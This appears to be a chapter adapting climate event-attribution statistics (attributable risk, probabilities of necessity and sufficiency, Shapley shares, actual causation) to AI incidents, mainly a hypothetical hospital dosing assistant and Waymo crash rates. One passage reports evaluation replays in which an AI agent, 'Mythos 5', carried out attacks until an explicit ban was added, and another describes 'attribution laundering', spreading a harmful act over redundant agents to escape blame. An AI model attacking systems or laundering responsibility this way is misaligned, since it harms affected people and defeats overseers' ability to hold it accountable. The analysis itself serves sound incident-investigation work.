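1. They defined the event as a European summer more than 1.6°C hotter than the 1961–1990 average. The summer of 2003 was the first on record to pass that level.
2. They ran a climate model many times with the world as it was. Weather is chaotic, so some runs produced such a summer and others didn't.
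3. They ran it many times again without human influence, leaving only natural factors such as volcanoes and changes in the sun.
4. They compared how often the two sets of runs passed the threshold.

"Human contribution to the European heatwave of 2003" concluded that human influence had very likely at least doubled the risk of a summer as hot as that one or hotter. The estimate covers any summer that hot, whatever weather produced it.

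The definition of the event can matter as much as the simulation. One team concluded that a severe heatwave in Russia in 2010 was largely natural, and another that human influence was significant. The US National Academies' *Attribution of Extreme Weather Events in the Context of Climate Change* (2016) explains that the teams had answered different questions. Warming had added little to the temperature, but it had turned a heatwave expected once in 99 years into one expected once in 33. An error by an AI system could likewise make severe injuries three times as common while barely changing how bad the typical injury is.

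### The fraction of attributable risk

Let p1 be the probability of the harm with the factor present and p0 the probability without it. The factor adds p1 − p0 to the risk. Dividing that by the whole risk gives the fraction of attributable risk, or FAR:

FAR = (p1 − p0) / p1 = 1 − p0/p1

For the hospital's orders with a skipped check and no dose limit, p1 = 0.040 and p0 = 0.008, so FAR = 1 − 0.008/0.040 = 0.80. This is the 80% attributable fraction from the earlier comparison with a corrected version.

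The risk ratio, p1/p0, contains the same information as FAR and is 5 here. It is often better to report the risk ratio when effects are large, because large effects all give a FAR close to 1. A tenfold increase in risk gives a FAR of 0.90, and a hundredfold increase gives 0.99.

FAR is easily misused to calculate how much of an event's damage a particular factor caused. Researchers estimated that climate change was responsible for about three-quarters of the risk of Hurricane Harvey's rainfall, multiplied this fraction by damages of roughly $90 billion, and attributed $67 billion to climate change. Critics objected that this method assumes an event does no damage unless it passes the chosen threshold. Some of the same researchers later warned that FAR is not generally suitable for estimating how much of a specific impact was due to human influence.

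The 2003 heatwave shows how large the error can be. A later study used the relationship between temperature and deaths in London to attribute 64 of the city's estimated 315 heat deaths to climate change. Multiplying 315 by a FAR of one half, the lowest value consistent with "at least doubled", would have given 158. That figure is too high because heat below the threshold also kills people, and much of the heat would have occurred without climate change. For the same reason, a FAR of 0.80 doesn't mean that the wrong dose caused 80% of one patient's medical bills.

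### Necessary and sufficient causes

A FAR of 0.80 describes a group of orders. Hannart, Pearl and colleagues (2015), in *Causal counterfactual theory for the attribution of weather and climate-related events*, worked out when such a number also says something about causation in a single case. They used two probabilities from causal theory:

- The probability of necessity (PN) concerns a case where the factor was present and the harm occurred. It is the probability that the harm would not have occurred without the factor.
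- The probability of sufficiency (PS) concerns a case where both were absent. It is the probability that adding the factor would have produced the harm.

Hannart and colleagues give the example of someone who fires a gun in an apparently deserted place and hits a person a kilometre away. The probability of necessary causation (PN) is close to 1, because the victim would have been unhurt without the shot. The probability of sufficient causation (PS) is close to 0, because a bullet fired there would almost never hit anyone. They argue that someone assigning blame after the event needs PN, whereas someone planning for the future often needs PS as well.

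We can calculate PN and PS for the hospital by counting patients, if we assume for now that a wrong dose never protects anyone. Among 1,000 orders with the check skipped and the limit off, 8 patients would come to harm if all received the right dose. The same 8 and 32 more would come to harm if all received a wrong dose. So 32 of those 40 injuries would not have happened with the right dose, and PN = 32/40 = 0.80, the same as FAR. A wrong dose would injure 32 of the 992 patients whom the right dose would leave unharmed, so PS = 32/992 ≈ 0.03.

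| | Formula | Hospital | 2003 heatwave |
|---|---|---|---|
| PN | 1 − p0/p1 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| PS | (p1 − p0)/(1 − p0) | 0.03 | 0.007 |

The wrong dose was probably necessary for a given injury, but it was far from sufficient. The dispute is about the probability of necessity (PN), which is the chance that the patient would have been unharmed without the wrong dose. If the hospital's lawyer argues that the wrong dose can't have caused the injury because 96% of patients who got one were fine, she is giving evidence about the probability of sufficiency (PS), which is the chance that a wrong dose would injure a patient who would otherwise be fine.

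The heatwave column is only an illustration. Hannart and colleagues assumed that such a summer comes once in 125 years with human influence and once in 1,250 years without it. They say they picked these values arbitrarily from estimated ranges of 100 to 1,000 years and 350 to 2,500 years, which overlap.

PN and PS also depend on how long a period the event covers. When Hannart and colleagues redefined the event as at least one such summer in 200 years, assuming for simplicity that the yearly probabilities had stayed constant, both PN and PS came out at about 0.8. PN and PS also change in the hospital example if the harm is defined as at least one patient injured in 50 such orders. If the orders are independent, the probability of this harm is 0.87 with wrong doses and 0.33 with right ones, so PN falls to 0.62 and PS rises to 0.81. A manager deciding whether to fix the assistant should use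 these 50-order figures, but an injured patient should use the figures for her own order.

### If wrong doses went to sicker patients

PN equals FAR only under two assumptions. The first is that there is no confounding, so nothing else that affects the harm differs between the two groups. This holds in a climate model because the researchers set the greenhouse gas levels themselves. It may not hold in hospital records, because the assistant may make more mistakes on complicated patients, who are also more likely to come to harm whatever the dose.

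Suppose the patients who got wrong doses were frail enough that 16 per 1,000 of them, rather than 8, would have come to harm even with the right dose. The correct PN is then 1 − 16/40 = 0.60. If those patients were instead unusually healthy, PN would be higher than 0.80. Hannart and colleagues give a formula that corrects for confounding, but it requires the rate of harm that would have occurred if every order had carried the right dose. Learning that rate would normally require an experiment in which some patients were randomly given wrong doses, which no hospital will do.

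She can instead compare patients of similar age, weight and illness, which helps as long as the records include whatever made the patients different. But she should not adjust for things the AI system itself changed. If clinicians skip checks because they have the assistant, and she wants to measure its whole effect, comparing only orders that were checked the same way would leave out part of that effect.

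Replays can supply an unconfounded comparison for the software's part. The investigator can combine the results of her earlier replay (wrong doses in 60% of runs with the weight in pounds and 3% with it in kilograms) with the harm rates:

- Pounds: 0.60 × 40 + 0.40 × 8 = 27.2 patients harmed per 1,000 orders
- Kilograms: 0.03 × 40 + 0.97 × 8 ≈ 9.0 per 1,000

So the FAR for recording the weight in pounds is about 0.67. The replay removes confounding only from the first half of this calculation, because the 40 and the 8 still come from the records.

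### If a wrong dose sometimes protects

The second assumption is that the factor never prevents the harm. Hannart and colleagues think this is reasonable for global warming and heatwaves, since it is hard to imagine extra greenhouse gas preventing a heatwave. The assumption is less certain for doses. If a patient has an undiagnosed kidney problem, a dose that is too low by the usual formula might prevent an injury that the formula's dose would have caused.

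Without this assumption, PN can be higher. If wrong doses spared 3 of the 8 patients whom the right dose would have injured, only 5 of the 40 actual injuries would have happened anyway, and the wrong dose was necessary for the other 35. If wrong doses spared all 8, they were necessary for all 40 injuries. PN therefore lies between 0.80 and 1.

Jin Tian and Judea Pearl give the general formula in *Probabilities of Causation* (2013). Without confounding, PN is at least (p1 − p0)/p1, or zero if that is negative, and at most 1 or (1 − p0)/p1, whichever is smaller. The epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland had shown in 1989 that rates like these can only put limits on the probability of causation. PS also has limits, which for the hospital are 0.032 and 0.040.

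An investigator who has ruled out confounding can therefore say "at least 80%" without knowing whether wrong doses ever help anyone. With confounding, the true figure could be higher or lower.

The limits also apply only to the average injured patient. Suppose half the orders were for frail patients, who came to harm at a rate of 50 per 1,000 with a wrong dose and 15 with the right one, and half were for sturdier patients, with rates of 30 and 1. The average rates are still 40 and 8, but the lower limit on PN is 0.70 for a frail patient and 0.97 for a sturdy one. People arguing about a particular patient will want to put her in the group that suits their case, so the investigator should choose the groups before calculating anything.

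### How many orders are enough

The rates in the hospital table are treated so far as if they were known exactly. In practice they would be estimates from a limited number of orders. Suppose the investigator has 1,000 orders with wrong doses and 1,000 with right ones. A standard way to calculate the uncertainty uses the logarithm of the risk ratio:

1. The natural logarithm of 5 is 1.61.
2. Its standard error is √(1/40 − 1/1,000 + 1/8 − 1/1,000) ≈ 0.385, where 40 and 8 are the numbers of patients harmed.
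3. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a risk ratio between about 2.4 and 10.6.
4. Converting back gives a FAR between 0.57 and 0.91.

| Orders in each group | Patients harmed (wrong dose, right dose) | 95% interval for FAR |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40, 8 | 0.57 to 0.91 |
| 250 | 10, 2 | 0.10 to 0.96 |

With 250 orders in each group, the best estimate is still 0.80, but the data are also consistent with the wrong dose having almost no effect. Some courts ask for evidence that the risk doubled, and these data don't establish that.

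Most of the uncertainty comes from the 8 injuries in the comparison group. Even with an unlimited number of wrong-dose orders and the same 4% rate of harm, the first interval would only shrink to between 0.60 and 0.90. The investigator would do better to look for more orders with the right dose. A hospital should have plenty of those, but investigators tend to spend their time on the cases that went wrong.

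A FAR measures the size of an effect, so a FAR of 0.80 doesn't mean 80% confidence. The National Academies warn against this misreading with an example much like the hospital's, a FAR of 0.8 with an interval from 0.1 to 0.95, which leaves the true value very uncertain. An analyst who estimated a FAR of 0.1 with an interval from 0.05 to 0.15 could be quite sure that the effect is small. An interval that includes zero may only mean that there were too few cases, so it isn't evidence of no effect.

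### Guessing at the extremes

When an event is too rare to count, researchers have to extrapolate. Hannart and colleagues note that climate scientists typically have 10 to 100 runs of a model, far too few to count something that happens once in a thousand years. The scientists instead fit a curve to less extreme events and use its tail to estimate the probability of the rare one.

The choice of statistical model can change the estimate. *On the Importance of Tail Assumptions in Climate Extreme Event Attribution* (Li and Castro-Camilo, 2025) compared three models of rainfall extremes at several places at once. One widely used model assumes that places that tend to have heavy rain together still do so at the most extreme levels, although this link often weakens as the rain gets heavier. That model tended to inflate the estimated human influence in tests on simulated rainfall over Europe and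 the United States. In further tests on artificial data, where the right answer was known, modelling the link between places correctly mattered more than modelling the distribution at each place correctly.

Someone investigating AI incidents could make a similar mistake with safeguards. Suppose the hospital has never had a death from a wrong dose, and she uses records of minor injuries and near misses to estimate the risk of one. A death would probably require both the clinician's check and the dose limit to fail on a very large overdose. If she finds that they often fail together on small errors, she might assume the same of large ones. But clinicians may well notice a tenfold overdose even if they'd miss a 20% one, in which case her estimate would be too high. She should try several plausible assumptions and report how much her estimate changes.

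### Probabilities or storylines

Some climate scientists think that simulating a whole class of events is the wrong way to explain one of them. In the storyline approach, they identify the physical conditions that led to the actual event, such as sea temperatures and the position of a high-pressure system, and simulate those same conditions in a cooler world. Ted Shepherd, one of its early advocates, describes the approach as forensic. It usually gives an answer in degrees. For example, one study concluded that the European heatwave of 2003 and the Russian one of 2010 would have been 2.5 to 4°C cooler without climate change.

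Advocates of storylines say that probability-based studies produce false negatives. Climate models simulate wind patterns poorly, and the errors can hide a real effect of warming. Critics say that storylines produce false positives, wrongly finding that climate change influenced an event.

The underlying disagreement is about what to hold fixed. A storyline study takes the weather pattern as given, so it can miss any effect of climate change on how often that pattern occurs. A probability-based study tries to include this effect, but may estimate it badly. Risser, Ombadi and Wehner (2024) write in *Granger causal inference for climate change attribution* that storyline methods give only the change in an event's severity, not the change in its probability. But the climate scientist Kevin Trenberth and colleagues argue that a storyline is the only credible option for events that global models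 can't simulate adequately.

The 2021 heatwave in the Pacific north-west of North America was so extreme that it strained both methods. It broke some local records by more than 6°C. World Weather Attribution, a group that publishes rapid studies, used the probability-based method and estimated that climate change had made the heatwave at least 150 times more likely. Nicholas Leach and colleagues used weather forecasts that began from real conditions before the heat peaked, and estimated that climate change had made it eight times more likely and 1.3°C hotter. The corresponding FARs are 0.99 and 0.88, which look close even though one risk ratio is almost 19 times the other.

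Leach's forecasts started from three days to a few months before the peak. He told Tandon that a late start resembles a storyline, because the simulation stays close to what happened, while an early start is closer to the probability-based method.

Researchers can adjust a replay of an AI agent in the same way, by choosing where to restart it. In AISI's late replays of Mythos 5, for example, adding an explicit ban cut the number of runs with an attack from 25 to 3, which gives a FAR of 0.88 for the missing ban. That figure applies to an attack already under way, and a ban in the original instructions might have worked better or worse.

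Climate scientists disagree less about the two methods than they once did, and many now use both. Using both is usually sensible for an AI incident too. A replay from just before the error is best for explaining what happened in this run, but estimating how often it would happen requires a replay from the start or a set of comparable cases.

### Where AI comparisons can come from

AI deployments are easier to study than the climate because they don't reach everyone at once. Suppose the hospital switches the assistant on in half of its wards in March and in the rest in September. Over the summer, harm rises from 5 to 9 patients per 1,000 orders in the first group, and from 5 to 6 in the wards that don't have the assistant yet. The assistant can't have caused the rise in the second group, so 6 is a better estimate than 5 of what would have happened in the first group without it. This gives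 a FAR of 1 − 6/9 = 0.33, whereas a before-and-after comparison of the first group alone would give 1 − 5/9 = 0.44.

This works only if the two groups of wards would otherwise have changed in the same way. The hospital could make that likely by choosing at random which wards get the system first. If it starts with the wards that were struggling most, the comparison may be misleading. Investigators can make a similar comparison when some customers receive an update before others.

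When everyone gets the update on the same day, the investigator can only compare outcomes before and after it. Risser and colleagues warn that relying on observations alone is risky because anything that has risen steadily over the past century, such as the number of pet dogs, will correlate with global temperature. Similarly, if a hospital updates its software, hires new staff and admits sicker patients over the same winter, a before-and-after comparison alone can't separate the effects of these changes.

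AI investigators also have difficulties that climate scientists mostly don't:

- **Few incidents.** A hospital may have ten injuries to work with. Pooling cases from many hospitals helps, but they may use the system differently.
- **Changing versions.** A vendor that updates its model every month may never accumulate 1,000 wrong doses from one version. Combining versions gives a narrower interval around an average that may describe none of them.
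- **Use where risk is already high.** If hospitals first install the assistant in intensive care, patients treated with it will do worse than others even if it never makes a mistake.
- **Selective reporting.** If staff report every injury that follows a wrong dose but only half of those that follow a right one, the 8 becomes 4 and the FAR rises from 0.80 to 0.90.

The choice of which events to study can also distort the overall picture, even when every study is correct. The National Academies give a hypothetical example in which climate change has doubled the probability of half of all kinds of extreme event and halved the probability of the rest. As many kinds have become less likely as have become more likely, but most of the events that happen will be of the kinds that became more likely. Anyone who studies only those events will therefore conclude that climate change is making extremes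 more common. Collections of AI incidents have the same bias, because they include patients injured after a wrong recommendation from an AI assistant but leave out patients whom the assistant saved from a clinician's mistake.

### Robotaxi crash rates

Robotaxis are one of the few AI systems for which both p1 and p0 can be estimated from extensive real-world use. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024.

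The three researchers first had to deal with selective reporting. Robotaxi companies had to report even trivial contact to the federal regulator, whereas human drivers fail to report many real crashes to the police. The researchers read the companies' descriptions of 736 robotaxi crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. They kept 22% of the crashes, including doubtful cases. Only Waymo publishes the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate, so they could not calculate one for its competitors.

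| | Waymo, driverless | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 50 million | 222 billion |
| Crashes per million miles | 1.28 | 4.06 |
| Injury crashes per million miles | 0.28 | 1.49 |

Waymo's overall crash rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. The result varied by city, from 76% lower in Phoenix to 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 3% higher, but Waymo had only two crashes there.

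The estimate of p0 depends heavily on which human drivers are used for comparison. Teoh and colleagues counted 1.27 human injury crashes per million miles across the San Francisco urban area, which includes Oakland. Waymo's own comparison, which covers 271 million miles up to June 2026, uses a human rate of 6.71 for San Francisco. Waymo adjusts this rate to match the parts of the city where its cars drive most and to include the roughly one-third of injury crashes that people don't report. Adjusting for unreported crashes multiplies the rate by only about 1.5, so most of the gap must come from location and other differences in the data. Waymo had 76% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco by the first comparison and 90% fewer by the second, so the direction of the result is solid but its exact size is uncertain.

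Some of the driverless cars' advantage in injuries also comes from having fewer people inside to injure, which is unrelated to how well they drive. About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted were empty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimated this effect using fairly serious crashes from all the driverless operators. Someone was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human-driven ones. The driverless figure rose to 44% when Jang counted only robotaxis with passengers, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap.

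None of this can settle whether a robotaxi caused a particular crash. Putting Waymo's rates into the formula gives a FAR of 1 − 4.06/1.28 ≈ −2.2, which makes no sense as a share. The assumption that the factor never prevents the harm is false here, because robotaxis seem to prevent many crashes. Without that assumption, Tian and Pearl's limits on PN are 0 and 1, so the rates alone are compatible with any value of PN.

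At the human rate, 50 million miles would have produced about 203 crashes, and Waymo's robotaxis had 64. The same rates could arise in very different cases. Human drivers might have avoided only 5 of the 64 crashes, which would mean the robotaxis prevented 144 crashes that humans would have had. Or human drivers might have avoided all 64, which would mean the robotaxis prevented all 203.

Teoh and colleagues also judged the 64 crashes one by one, and considered the Waymo car the primary contributor in 5 and possibly in 5 more. These judgements are much more useful for a single crash than the 68%, but they rest on descriptions written by the company. Jang found that such descriptions can mislead a reader. When a language model used them to decide which vehicle had struck the other, it identified the robotaxi in only 7 of the 26 crashes where data on the point of contact showed that the robotaxi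 was the striking vehicle. As human readers, Teoh and colleagues may have been more sceptical, but they worked from the same kind of text.

A victim of a Waymo crash would need the car's sensor data and a reconstruction of what a different driver, or corrected software, would have done in the same seconds. Investigators had both for the Cruise dragging. The fact that Waymo's cars crash far less often than human drivers has almost no bearing on whether this car should have stopped.

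## Dividing a harm among causes that interact

For the hospital's worst orders, the attributable fractions are 0.80 for the wrong dose (W), 0.85 for the skipped check (C) and 0.75 for the missing dose limit (L), which total 2.40. Each fraction can describe what fixing that one cause would achieve, but the fractions can't be used directly as shares of the harm when an insurer or a contract requires shares that add up to 100%.

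Per 1,000 patients, 40 are harmed when all three factors are present and 1 when none are, which leaves 39 excess harms to divide. A wrong dose adds 1 harm when it is the only factor and 32 when the other two are already present. Its share of the 39 could therefore be anything from 3% to 82%, depending on how we assign the harms that needed several factors.

### The Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a group's winnings among its members. To apply it to a harm, an investigator introduces the causes one at a time, in every possible order (six orders for three causes), and assigns each cause the average amount of harm it adds.

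| Order | W adds | C adds | L adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| W, C, L | 1 | 8 | 30 |
| W, L, C | 1 | 34 | 4 |
| C, W, L | 7 | 2 | 30 |
| C, L, W | 32 | 2 | 5 |
| L, W, C | 4 | 34 | 1 |
| L, C, W | 32 | 6 | 1 |
| **Average** | **12.83** | **14.33** | **11.83** |
| **Share of the 39** | **33%** | **37%** | **30%** |

In the top row, the wrong dose raises the harm from 1 to 2, the skipped check from 2 to 10, and the missing limit from 10 to 40.

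The Shapley value is easier to judge when computed by a shortcut that splits each harm equally among the factors it needs. W gets the 1 harm it does alone, half of the 6 that need W and C, half of the 3 that need W and L, and a third of the 22 that need all three factors, which is 1 + 3 + 1.5 + 7.33 = 12.83. Splitting the 22 harms equally doesn't establish which factor they belong to.

Other rules give other answers:

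| Rule | W | C | L | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one cause, keep the others | 32 | 34 | 30 | 96 |
| Add one cause to none | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Average of removing and adding | 16.5 | 18 | 15.5 | 50 |
| Order of events (limit off, wrong dose, skipped check) | 4 | 34 | 1 | 39 |
| Removal effects, scaled down to fit | 13.0 | 13.8 | 12.2 | 39 |
| Shapley value | 12.8 | 14.3 | 11.8 | 39 |

Only the bottom three rows divide the 39 exactly. Following the order of events assigns 87% of the harm to the clinician for acting last, which repeats the light-switch mistake.

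### What an equal split assumes

The argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only rule with four properties. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, apply it to AI agents that act at the same time, and discuss all four:

- **Efficiency.** The shares add up to the whole amount, with nothing left over.
- **Symmetry.** Two causes that make the same difference in every combination get the same share.
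- **Null player.** A cause that never makes a difference gets nothing.
- **Additivity.** Shares worked out separately for two harms add up to the share of both together.

Additivity holds if the hospital adds the number of rashes to the number of deaths. It can fail if the hospital instead calculates the chance that a patient suffers either one, and Mu and Najib show that it fails in general for their agents.

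People are likely to dispute two of the properties, efficiency and symmetry. Efficiency rules out attributing 22 of the harms to the combination and not to any single factor. Symmetry means that the reasons behind a cause don't affect its share of the harm. If somebody switched off the dose limit to avoid annoying pop-ups, and a clinician skipped a check because a patient in the next bed had stopped breathing, the rule would give both acts the same share whenever their numbers matched.

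It also treats ordinary background conditions like any other cause. A forest fire needs oxygen as well as lightning, but hardly anyone would give oxygen half the blame. *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions* (Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim, 2025) deals with this by comparing each cause with what it would normally have been, so oxygen, which is nearly always present, gets almost no share.

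As a rule for dividing blame, their adjustment would reward the hospital ward for making a habit of skipping checks. Suppose clinicians there skip 90% of checks, while wrong doses and a missing limit are so rare that the normal case has neither. Putting that baseline into the Shapley calculation cuts the skipped check's share from 37% to 4% and raises the wrong dose's share from 33% to 51%. The adjusted shares are still a reasonable answer to the question of what was unusual about this order.

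The result also depends on whether the investigator divides the harm among factors or parties. Suppose the hospital was responsible for both the skipped check and the missing limit. If she divides the harm between two parties instead of three factors, the wrong dose adds 1 when it comes first and 32 when it comes second, an average of 16.5. The assistant's share rises from 33% to 42%, although nothing about the incident has changed. The assistant's vendor would prefer to count factors and the hospital would prefer parties, so the investigator should choose the method before anyone has seen the numbers.

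### When either of two causes was enough

Suppose an infusion pump takes instructions from two AI agents and runs at the higher of the two rates. Both send the same excessive rate. Correcting either agent alone would not have prevented the overdose, so neither passes the but-for test.

Halpern and Pearl's definition of actual causation, which already sorted out the two rock-throwers, was built for cases like this. Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles (2025), in *Searching for actual causes*, set out its most influential version. Something is an actual cause of a harm if:

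1. It happened, and so did the harm.
2. For some set of other facts held as they actually were, changing it would have prevented the harm.
3. No smaller part of it meets these conditions.

Neither agent meets the second condition alone, but the two together do. The pair is therefore the cause, and each agent is part of that cause.

If the pump instead obeyed whichever message arrived first and ignored the other, the agents would be in the same position as the rock-throwers. The agent whose message arrived first would be a cause by itself, and the other wouldn't be a cause at all.

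For both of these pumps, the Shapley value assigns half the harm to each agent, because either agent alone would have produced the overdose. Even the agent whose message the pump ignored gets half. An investigator therefore has to establish the actual causes before dividing the harm among them. This can take a lot of work, because the number of combinations of facts to check grows exponentially with the number of facts. Reyd and colleagues offer faster algorithms that find most of the causes, with a setting that trades speed for completeness.

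Hana Chockler and Halpern added degrees of responsibility in 2004. A cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the harm depended on this cause alone. At the pump that obeys the higher rate, one agent would have to change before the harm depended on the other alone, so k = 1 and each agent gets 1/2. With five such agents, each would get 1/5.

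These degrees are not shares, since they can add up to more than 1. If a hospital patient's harm required all three factors, removing any one of them would have prevented it. Each factor therefore has k = 0 and a degree of responsibility of 1, for a total of 3. The formula also belongs to an earlier version of Halpern and Pearl's definition. Sardianos and colleagues point out that k counts departures from what actually happened, whereas the newer version only lets the analyst hold facts as they were.

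In *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) replace the yes-or-no verdict with a score. They imagine a bank that checks credit scores only for men and rejects everyone else. Alice, who has bad credit, is rejected. If she had been a man, the bank would have checked her score and rejected her anyway. If her credit had been good, it would have rejected her for being a woman. The but-for test therefore identifies neither factor as a cause, and SHAP, a popular tool that uses Shapley values to explain a model's predictions, attributes the rejection to them about equally. But the bank never looked at her credit. If the analyst holds fixed the fact that she didn't fail a credit check and changes only her gender, she gets the loan.

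Halpern and Pearl's definition tests whether any choice of fixed facts reveals a dependence like this. Urbaniak and colleagues' proposed score, Probabilistic Causal Impact, averages over many such choices, weighted by how reasonable they are. For each choice, it combines whether the outcome would have persisted if the factor had stayed the same and whether it would have changed if the factor had been different. The weights matter when a cause worked only through a fluke. In one of their examples, a person drops a match far from a petrol station, and it sets fire to the tail of a passing squirrel, which runs to the pumps. Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, this person caused the fire just as much as someone who drops a match beside a pump. Suitable weights reduce the squirrel route's contribution to the score.

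Averaging makes large causal models manageable because a computer can sample the choices instead of checking them all. But a rare but real dependence can barely affect the average, or the sample can miss it. The method also needs a causal model that specifies what would have happened under each change, and building that model is most of the work for an AI incident. The scores don't add up to a fixed total, so they can rank causes but can't divide the damages among them.

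### Harm spread over redundant agents

Sardianos and colleagues worry that somebody could create a case like the two-agent pump on purpose. They call it attribution laundering: spreading a harmful act over interchangeable agents until removing any one of them changes nothing. Their HANSARD design includes a number meant to expose this, the synergy residual:

ρ = (harm removed by taking out all the agents − sum of the harms removed by taking out each one alone) / harm removed by taking out all the agents

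At the pump, removing both agents prevents all of the harm, but removing only one prevents none of it, so ρ = (1 − 0) / 1 = 1, the highest possible value. For the hospital's three factors, the same formula gives ρ = (39 − 96) / 39 ≈ −1.46.

A value near 1 means that no single agent was decisive and the combination did the harm, as with the pump, whose agents could replace each other. A negative value means that changing any one of several factors would have prevented much of the harm, as in the hospital, where the factors depended on each other. The causes interact strongly in both cases.

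Sardianos and colleagues describe the residual as "a comparison, not a decomposition" and warn against reading 1 − ρ as the part of the harm that individuals caused. For the hospital, that reading would attribute 246% of the harm to individuals. They would report Shapley shares next to the residual and leave the verdict to others.

They also say that nobody has studied how the residual behaves when a system is partly redundant, and it fails in some simple cases. Suppose the pump had a third agent that should have blocked any overdose but let this one through. Correcting that agent alone would have prevented the harm, while correcting either sender alone still would not. The residual would be (1 − 1) / 1 = 0, the same as for causes that don't interact, even though the two senders are still redundant.

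Shapley shares have a related weakness, which is that a company could reduce its systems' combined share by running a spare copy. With one sender and one faulty blocking agent, each gets half of the harm. With two identical senders, the blocking agent gets two-thirds and each sender gets a sixth, so a company running both senders has a combined share of a third instead of a half. A high residual doesn't prove bad intent either, because engineers often duplicate agents so that a service keeps running when one fails. A sensible precaution is to count copies under one company's control as a single cause.

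### Ability, knowledge and design

Several newer proposals try to base each cause's share of the harm on more than the size of its effect. Mu and Najib imagine two self-driving cars approaching a snowy junction. The cars will certainly crash if neither brakes. A car that brakes may still slide, with a probability of 0.2 for car 1 and 0.6 for car 2. In the example, neither car brakes, and they crash.

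Even if both had braked, both would have slid with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, so Mu and Najib divide only the avoidable 0.88. For each car's share, they assume that any car not yet counted does its best to avoid the crash:

- Car 1: the average of 0.6 − 0.12 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.64
- Car 2: the average of 0.2 − 0.12 and 1 − 0.6, which is 0.24

Car 1 bears more because it had the better chance of stopping and didn't use it. If both cars had braked and crashed anyway, both shares would be zero.

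This fits the intuition that people should answer for what they could have prevented, but it also creates a bad incentive. Car 1's maker could halve its responsibility by fitting brakes as poor as car 2's, which would reduce car 1's share to 0.32. To avoid this, the comparison has to use the brakes the car should have had.

In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) focus on what a party *should* have been able to do. They object that actual causation and Shapley values put more blame on whoever contributes more to a task. Their scheme covers AI systems that decide alone when confident and ask a human when unsure. For each bad outcome, they ask whether a human deciding alone would have avoided it.

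If a human would have avoided the mistake, the AI system and whoever designed its rule for asking a human for help are responsible. If a human would have made the same mistake and the system asked for help, the human who decided is responsible. If the system didn't ask, it and the designer are responsible even though asking would have changed nothing, because a system that can ask for help should always consider whether a human might prevent a bad outcome.

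At the hospital, this scheme would hold the vendor responsible because its assistant did not flag a weight that had no unit, regardless of what the clinician would have done with a warning. That seems right as a standard for designers. But the scheme gives no percentages, and it is harsh on a clinician who gets a flagged case that no human could have handled correctly. It also doesn't require a responsible party to have been a cause of the harm, so a report shouldn't present its results as findings about causation.

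In *Causal Liability in Autonomous Systems*, Aryan, Chockler and Mousavi compare each component with its specification, which is what its supplier promised it would do. They look for the smallest sets of components whose repair would have prevented the failure, and measure how much repairing each component contributes within those sets.

In one example, a car brakes with a force of 420, when 250 or more is too much. Its speed and distance readings are each 10 too high, and a braking setting is 8 too high. Repairing any two of these brings the force below 250, but repairing only one doesn't. The speed and distance components are each assigned about 35% of the harm, and the braking setting is assigned 30% because its error was smaller. The control unit also had a small error, but it is assigned none of the harm because repairing it never changes whether the car brakes too hard.

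Aryan and colleagues also show when an investigator can analyse parts of a system separately. If a crash requires both the emergency braking and the automatic lane change to fail, repairing either subsystem would have prevented it, so no smallest set of repairs mixes components from both. With three components in each subsystem, the investigator has 14 combinations to check instead of 63. They call such subsystems "causally non-interacting", which is confusing because the two failures interact strongly in the usual sense, since the crash required both.

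In tests on random artificial systems with 5 to 14 components, the method's shares were identical to Shapley values in at least three-quarters of cases and took far less time to compute. The method suits components with precise specifications, such as brakes and sensors. A dosing assistant may also have a precise specification, because there is a right dose. An AI agent told to "sort out the ward's discharge letters" has no such specification, so suppliers would have to agree on what counts as correct before they could divide the harm.

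### Removing one producer or adding one

Climate scientists have started dividing the harm from warming among individual companies. Callahan and Mankin (2025), in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, studied 111 fossil-fuel producers. They simulated the climate with all emissions, then simulated it again without a given company's emissions. They used the difference to estimate changes in the hottest five days of each year, and used those changes to estimate lost income.

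They estimate that extreme heat would have cost the world $1.98 trillion less between 1991 and 2020 without Chevron's emissions, with a 90% range of $0.79 to $3.57 trillion. The figure is $2.05 trillion for Saudi Aramco and $28 trillion for all 111 producers together.

Removal works better here than at the hospital. The estimates for the five largest producers add up to $9.4 trillion, and removing all five at once gives about $9 trillion. The two totals are close because losses rise almost in a straight line with emissions, by $834 billion for each extra percentage point of the historical total. When effects nearly add up, the choice of rule for dividing the harm makes little difference to the result.

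It matters much more for the probability of an extreme heatwave, which can rise very steeply with temperature. Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors*, traced 213 heatwaves to 180 producers of fossil fuels and cement, and calculated each producer's effect in two ways:

- **All but one.** Take today's climate and remove the producer's warming.
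- **Add one to none.** Take a climate without the producers' warming and add only this one's.

A tonne of carbon dioxide has more effect in a climate that others have already warmed, so removal usually gives a small producer a much larger effect on a very rare heatwave. Quilcaille and colleagues expected the true contribution to lie between the two figures, so they averaged them. That average is the Shapley value when there are only two causes, but with three the averages may not add up to the whole, as with the hospital's total of 50. Averaging worked well across many small producers. The averaged contributions failed to reproduce the total probability for only one heatwave, which the researchers dropped.

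They found that each producer's emissions had made between 16 and 53 of the heatwaves, depending on the producer, at least 10,000 times more likely. They say that one producer's emissions alone would have made these heatwaves possible. The word "alone" is hard to defend, because half of each average comes from removing the producer from a climate that everyone else has warmed.

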